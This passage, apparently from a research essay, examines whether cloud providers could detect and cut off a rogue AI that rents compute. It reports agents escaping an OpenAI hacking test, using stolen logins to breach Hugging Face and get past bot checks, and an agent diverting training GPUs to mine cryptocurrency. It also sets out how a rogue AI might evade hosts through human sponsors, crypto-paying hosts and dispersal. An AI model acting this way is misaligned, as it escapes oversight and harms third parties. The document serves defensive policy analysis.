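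The share prices don't measure the value of the lost Chinese customers. Investors were also reacting to the trouble at Nvidia, and lower rental prices hurt every neocloud, including any that never had a Chinese customer.

As the first section showed, a provider that cuts off a customer can lose more from the lower rent the next customer pays than from the time its chips sit idle. Cutting off one customer has almost no effect on market rents. But when a rule makes many providers cut off the same kind of customer at once, they all compete for the remaining customers, and rents fall. A provider that refuses such customers early, on its own, loses less money.

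Suppose a provider dropped a tenant with a five-year contract worth $1.2 billion and took three months to find another at 7% less. The vacancy would cost it $60 million and the lower price about $80 million more. It would gain from dropping the tenant only if it expected the contract to cause more than about $140 million in other losses. Before November 2026 the rentals were legal, so most providers presumably expected far smaller losses. Afterwards, a neocloud that ignored the rule risked losing its supply of new chips, which could put it out of business.

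### Legitimate trade or a loophole?

The main argument for restricting rentals is that it makes little sense to stop a Chinese laboratory from buying a chip if the laboratory can rent the same chip over the internet and train the same model. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Supporters also argue that rentals help Chinese developers catch up with American ones, and that cutting them off would give the US government more to bargain with.

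Others saw the rentals as ordinary trade that might even serve American interests. Tan sets out several of their arguments. Chinese companies that depend on American chips have less reason to build up Chinese suppliers, and their use of American clouds may let intelligence agencies see some of their work. Washington can cut off access only once, so doing it too early would give up leverage it might need later. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Some critics also doubted that single customers mattered much, since INF Tech's 2,300 chips were far too few to train a new frontier model, though that argument is weaker for Tencent's 15,000.

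The consistency argument seems technically right, since a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one, but it doesn't follow that providers were behaving badly. If the original restrictions on chip sales were a mistake, the rentals did no harm, and even people who supported those restrictions disagreed about whether to extend them to rentals. Successive administrations could have attached conditions to exported chips and chose not to, so a company in Jakarta could reasonably conclude that the US government didn't object very strongly.

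### Whether anyone refused the business

There is no well-documented case of a compute provider turning away Chinese tenants before Nvidia or the government pushed it to. Some may have done so quietly, since companies rarely announce that they have turned a customer away. But the large American clouds were offering the chips, smaller companies specialised in renting them out, and demand was high enough in spring 2026 that many providers could probably have found other tenants.

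The closest thing to a refusal came from Anthropic, which sells access to AI models rather than renting out computers. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, including their foreign subsidiaries, though no law required it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic's motives may have been mixed, because Chinese AI developers compete with it, but its decision shows that a company can turn away a lot of legal revenue if its leaders care enough about the risk.

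Compute providers' willingness to serve Chinese companies is only moderate evidence about how they would treat a rogue AI. The providers could tell themselves that these customers were legitimate businesses training chatbots, and they were often right, but that would be harder to say about a program that had escaped from its developer. The delay is more worrying. If providers keep a good customer until the law clearly requires them to drop it, and that takes more than three years, a rogue AI could do a great deal in the meantime.

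Once the government did act, the chip sellers enforced its policy within days. Because neoclouds depend on very few suppliers, those suppliers can put pressure on companies that no American regulator visits by threatening to withhold chips. Networks used similar leverage against a single host when they disconnected McColo, but Nvidia can use it against much of an industry.

This leverage works less well against a customer nobody has identified. A provider can look up a Chinese company's headquarters and owners, at least if the company doesn't hide behind shell companies. For a rogue AI, there would be no headquarters to find, and an ownership check would stop at whichever company or person had signed the contract. A rogue AI with eight B300s would also use only about 4% of the computing power that triggers the rule, and it would appear as one small company among many on a customer list that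 a neocloud sent to Nvidia.

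## AI agents as cloud customers

Software now chooses and orders the servers on many customer accounts, and providers are competing for this business. In April 2026 Cloudflare announced that "agents can now be Cloudflare customers", under an arrangement it developed with the payment company Stripe. On its page for the product, Stripe quotes executives at the web host Vercel, the database company Neon and the analytics company PostHog welcoming it.

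Cloud providers have a commercial reason to let AI agents buy from them. An agent picks services from a catalogue to fit its user's request, and the user may not have heard of any of them. A provider that agents can't buy from would lose those sales without knowing about them.

### How an agent opens an account

Cloudflare (2026) explains the process in *Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy*. A person first signs in to Stripe and tells a coding agent what to build. The agent chooses services from the catalogue, such as a web address and hosting for the site. Stripe then vouches for the person's identity. If the person's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare immediately creates one and returns credentials that the agent can use. If an account already exists, the person has to approve the agent's access to it.

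Stripe sends Cloudflare a token for billing the person, so the agent never sees a card number. If the person hasn't given Stripe a payment method, the agent asks for one. The person must also accept Cloudflare's terms of service. Apart from these steps, the agent can go from having no account to running a public website without human help.

The legal customer is therefore the human who agreed to the contract and owes the money, although the agent is called a customer in marketing. Cloudflare can question or sue that person if the agent does damage.

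By default, Stripe lets an agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, though the user can raise the limit. At the November 2026 index rate, $100 would rent the eight-GPU B300 server from the first section for about an hour and three-quarters. An agent that bought from 20 providers could spend $2,000 a month without a higher limit. The cap protects users from careless agents, but it does little to protect other people, because a phishing site costs far less than $100 a month to run.

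A rogue AI could use this route if its user had stopped watching it, if it had stolen someone's Stripe login, or if it had found a person or company willing to sign in for it.

Cloudflare also relies on Stripe to identify the person, and it has invited any other platform with signed-in users to do the same. A provider's knowledge of its customers would then depend on how carefully each platform checks them. Platforms have to contact Cloudflare to join, so Cloudflare can presumably turn away the careless ones.

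Stripe issues the tokens for every provider in the catalogue, so it could presumably cut an agent off from all of them at once. This is an advantage over ordinary sign-ups. Docker closed thousands of miners' accounts and more miners kept arriving, but an agent that lost its Stripe user would need a new human sponsor as well as a new email address.

In the same announcement, Cloudflare offered $100,000 in credit to every new startup that incorporates through Stripe's company-formation service. A rogue AI that persuaded someone to be the named founder of a startup might therefore run for a long time without paying, though Cloudflare would then have financial reasons to investigate the account.

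An agent with cryptocurrency may not need a sponsor. Some small hosts accept cryptocurrency in advance and ask new customers for little more than an email address. These hosts take no credit risk, since the customer has already paid and can't reverse the payment. In the first section's model, credit risk is the main reason a host asks who its customer is. These hosts mostly sell cheap servers, so an agent that needed its own GPUs would have fewer hosts to choose from.

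### The agent that scanned a hobby network

DN42 is a network that volunteers run as a hobby, mostly on small rented servers. According to Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, an account that presented itself as an AI agent asked DN42's administrators on 9 May 2026 to register it so that it could index the network. The agent's operator had given it full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42 to find which services were running.

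The agent greatly overestimated what the job needed. InfoQ reports that it rented five large machines, each with 48 virtual processor cores, to scan at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare. Together, the machines had more than five times that bandwidth. The agent then ran its set-up instructions repeatedly, which duplicated the equipment and the charges.

About a day after the scanning began, the operator, not AWS, shut the agent down after seeing a card charge of $6,531.30, and wrote on DN42's site that it cost too much. About an hour later, the network's mailing list received an email with the size of the bill and a request for donations. Kelly warns that this account relies on a write-up by one DN42 member, Lan Tian, and on what the operator said.

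If the story is accurate, the episode ended because the cardholder became alarmed. An agent that spends its own earnings has no cardholder to alarm. Spending $6,500 a day, such an agent would run out of money quickly unless it earned a lot, but one that chose its machines more sensibly could have scanned the network for a few dollars.

AWS eventually cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894. If supplying the machines cost AWS 60% of the price, as in the earlier example of a hijacked account, it lost about $2,000 on this customer. Refunds like this give AWS some reason to catch runaway agents early. But AWS refunds customers who complain, and a rogue AI would have good reason not to draw attention to its account.

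### Mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, reports that an AI agent called ROME diverted GPUs from its training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do this, and the mining didn't help with its tasks.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first thought this was an ordinary break-in or a configuration mistake. The alerts kept returning, and the researchers eventually matched them to the times when the agent was active.

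In this case, a provider's security product caught a misbehaving agent. It helped that mining traffic is easy to recognise, and that the alert went to a research team that was paying for the GPUs and wanted the mining to stop. If a rogue AI held the account, it would receive the alert instead.

### Did the agents that attacked Hugging Face pay for anything?

A much larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got out. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

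OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was on contract to METR from Redwood Research, an AI-safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model.

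Wijk and colleagues do not record the agents paying for anything. The agents worked on OpenAI's own machines, logged in to other services with credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and used a server that somebody else had rented. Fortune cites OpenAI's statement that the agents used exposed logins to get into four accounts on four services. A few agents traded with each other, exchanging favours rather than money.

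The researchers could have missed a small purchase. Their records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July, and they used AI to search the transcripts, which were far too long for people to read. They were also looking for collaboration and deception, not purchases. Still, the agents would probably have mentioned a purchase that helped the attack, because they shared useful discoveries with each other.

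The agents also tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts. The site rejected some of them as bots because their traffic came from an OpenAI server, and OpenAI told the researchers that it had seen no attempt succeed. The agents got around this by using stolen logins. One agent, choosing between stolen accounts, looked for the more established one because the owner of a private dataset would be more likely to approve its request.

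On 19 July, after the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents running a different internal model obtained credentials for OpenAI's own account at a public cloud. OpenAI reports that the agents used the credentials to set up load balancers, which distribute internet traffic among servers. Clouds normally charge for these, so OpenAI presumably paid, and the provider would have seen a slight increase in a very large customer's usage.

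The incident is poor evidence on whether a rogue AI would rent computing honestly. As far as anyone has reported, the agents had no money. They were trying to cheat on a test rather than survive for months, and they already had plenty of computing at OpenAI's expense. The incident does suggest that agents may not bother to buy computing if they can take it.

### Who noticed, and who stopped them

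OpenAI was in a much better position to notice the agents than a cloud provider would be, because it ran the test and kept records of what the agents did and much of their reasoning. It still took a long time to understand what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI or others did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
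| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI took an internal service offline after agents had overloaded and compromised it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out and contacted Modal, whose server they were using |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents and stopped the test |

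OpenAI took 55 days from the first sighting to stop the test, although the attack on Hugging Face came late in that period. It has acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Strange traffic may have seemed less alarming because the agents were supposed to be hacking things. A cloud provider would have the same difficulty judging strange traffic from customers that are security companies, and it would know much less about what their software was doing.

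Most of the agents had already stopped before Hugging Face acted. A large share stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs unexpectedly. Nobody has reported that the runs were ended deliberately in response to the attack.

None of the agents alerted a human about the others, either, and the researchers found at most six that considered it. Hosts usually learn about abuse from outsiders, and this result is a reason not to count on other AI systems to report it.

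### A neocloud with a paying customer

The rented server belonged to a customer of Modal, one of the neoclouds in the first section's price comparison. The customer had published a program that let anyone on the internet run code without a password. Agents were running code on the server by the morning of 9 July, about four days before Hugging Face contacted Modal.

Modal and OpenAI both said that the agents hadn't compromised Modal's platform or the barriers between its customers. Modal added that its customers' programs don't accept unidentified visitors by default. It recommended that customers require a login and limit which outside computers their programs can reach.

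Modal seems right that its customer left the machine unsecured. But Modal didn't say in its statement whether it had noticed anything during those four days. It had little financial reason to look, because the customer was presumably paying for the machine as usual.

Good security between customers may even have weakened that reason, because it keeps *H*, the harm to a provider's other customers, close to zero. Blocklists made spam a problem for those customers, but the agents on Modal's server harmed another company, which had to discover this itself and then ask Modal for help.

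A hostile tenant would do more harm to a neocloud with weaker barriers between customers, so that neocloud would have more reason to remove it. The neocloud would also be easier to break into, and a rogue AI that can take over other customers' GPUs has less need to rent its own. Better security would make such an AI more likely to pay for GPUs, which would help only if providers also monitored paying customers.

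### Is rented computing easy to shut down?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) estimated that rogue AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a company's staff or suppliers to redirect payments. At the index rental rate for Nvidia's B300 chips, each $100 million would rent about 1,600 chips for a year.

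METR recognised that rogue AI agents might struggle to get advanced chips from sellers that check their customers, because the agents have no legal standing. It thought they could plausibly get around the checks with shell companies, or use gaming chips, which people can usually buy or rent without proving who they are. It also judged that agents that hid competently in many small clusters could keep the authorities from finding most of those clusters.

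Rented computing would arguably be the easiest kind to take away from a rogue AI. Every rented machine has an owner who can switch it off in seconds, whereas a botnet is spread over thousands of hijacked home computers. Payments leave records that investigators can follow from one host to the next. METR's example also depends on defrauding people, and banks and police already look for fraudsters.

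All of this assumes that a host knows which customer to cut off and is willing to do it. The Dutch bulletproof host was often unwilling. An AI that earned its money honestly would draw no complaints, and it could spread its copies over many hosts and countries, so losing one server would cost it only a few days' rent.

The more a rogue AI earns per server, the more of its servers hosts would have to find and remove to stop it from growing. Suppose each eight-GPU server costs the AI $42,000 a month and brings in $60,000. If the AI spends all its revenue on servers, it grows by 43% a month, and hosts have to remove more than 30% of its servers every month to make it shrink. If each server brings in only $45,000, removing 7% a month is enough.

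If hosts removed a fifth of the AI's servers every month, the AI would keep growing as long as each server earned more than $52,500. A fifth is roughly the share of MaxiDed's abuse-permitting servers that hosts shut down early. The calculation assumes that the AI can always find another host and more work, which favors the AI, especially once thousands of its copies are competing for the same programming jobs.

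People who disagree about whether a rogue AI that pays for its computing would be easy to stop can still agree about what a host can do to a single server. They need to settle how profitable each copy of the AI would be and how many copies hosts would recognise. An AI that barely covered its server rent would be vulnerable even if hosts were quite careless about finding its copies.

### What a host would do with a warning

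Terms like AWS's would let a host suspend a customer at once if an AI company warned that the customer was a runaway copy of its model. If the warning contained only an internet address, the host would first have to work out who had been using it at the time. If a reseller had rented the machine, the host might know only the reseller's name.

The host would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack by comparing findings with Hugging Face. Both companies had found the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. A host with one email from a stranger would have much less evidence, and it would have to consider that the sender might be trying to get a competitor taken offline.

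None of this matters much when a tenant is attacking other people, because the host can act on evidence of the attack without deciding whether a person or a program is behind it. For example, Hugging Face could ask Modal for help a week before anyone had publicly identified the attacker as OpenAI's agents.

A rogue AI would be harder for a cloud provider to deal with if it had escaped but done nothing else wrong. The provider would have no attack to confirm, and inspecting the AI's rented server might break the provider's promises to customers. The provider could ask to speak by phone with the person responsible for the account, but a current AI system might well be able to imitate a person, and the request would alert the AI that it was under suspicion.

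The model gives a rough idea of whether a host would gain financially by removing an AI tenant after a warning. Suppose the host thinks the warning has a one-in-ten chance of being right and that, if it is right, the AI would do $10 million of damage to outsiders by staying. The expected damage is then $1 million, the same as in the first section's example, so the host again gains by removing the tenant if it expects to bear more than about 1.1% of that damage.

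A written warning makes that more likely, because the host can't later claim it didn't know. An AI company that wants a host to act should probably send its warning to the host's lawyers as well as to the address for abuse reports. It should probably also include evidence the host can check without opening the customer's files.

The AI company would have few other ways to stop the copy. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the research model, ended its training and locked its weights in restricted storage. It could do this within days because it controlled the machines. Those steps would not have affected a copy on a server rented elsewhere, and the server's host would have had to act.

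### Proposals to give providers duties

Some researchers want to give compute providers legal duties instead of relying on their goodwill. The best-known proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) by Heim, Fist and colleagues, suggests that providers could protect AI systems from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, verify what those customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules.

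The proposal is meant to limit the loss of privacy. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can often tell whether a customer is training a large model, and roughly how much computing the customer has used, mostly from information they already have. Providers wouldn't have to read the customer's data or code, which would fit with AWS's refusal to inspect customers' machines.

But the proposal is aimed mainly at companies that train very large models. Its example is President Biden's now-revoked 2023 order, which set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Eight B300s running nonstop at their top speed for 16-bit numbers would take more than 150 years to reach that. A rogue AI that only ran itself on those chips would never reach the threshold, because it wouldn't be training anything.

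A duty on providers that covered small customers would need a criterion other than size. Lawmakers could require providers to have a named, reachable human for every account that runs unattended, and to suspend the account if that person can't be found after a credible warning. Cloudflare and Stripe already collect much of this information under their arrangement. Such a rule would catch an AI with an invented owner, but not one that had paid a real person to act as its contact.

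Cost is a serious objection, because nearly all agents are honest. Suppose a provider has a million customers who run agents, ten of them rogue. A test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one honest customer in 1,000 would flag about 1,009 accounts, more than 99% of them innocent. At the $50,000 per mistaken suspension assumed in the comparison with Meta, suspending every flagged account would cost $50 million. Checking each account first, at $100 apiece, would cost about $101,000, and the provider could then suspend only the customers who failed the check.

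A large cloud provider could easily afford these checks, but they might not be worth doing for a host that earns $5 a month from each customer. Strict rules could put small hosts out of business or push their customers to hosts in countries without them. A rogue AI would probably be among the customers most willing to move.

The harm to privacy is harder to estimate in money. Journalists and dissidents sometimes rent servers anonymously because a government would punish them if it learned their names. A register of everyone who runs an unattended program would be useful to such a government, and to thieves. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring registration only for GPU servers, which few dissidents need. That would leave out agents that run on cheap servers and buy access to a model elsewhere, so the companies selling that access would have to check those customers instead.
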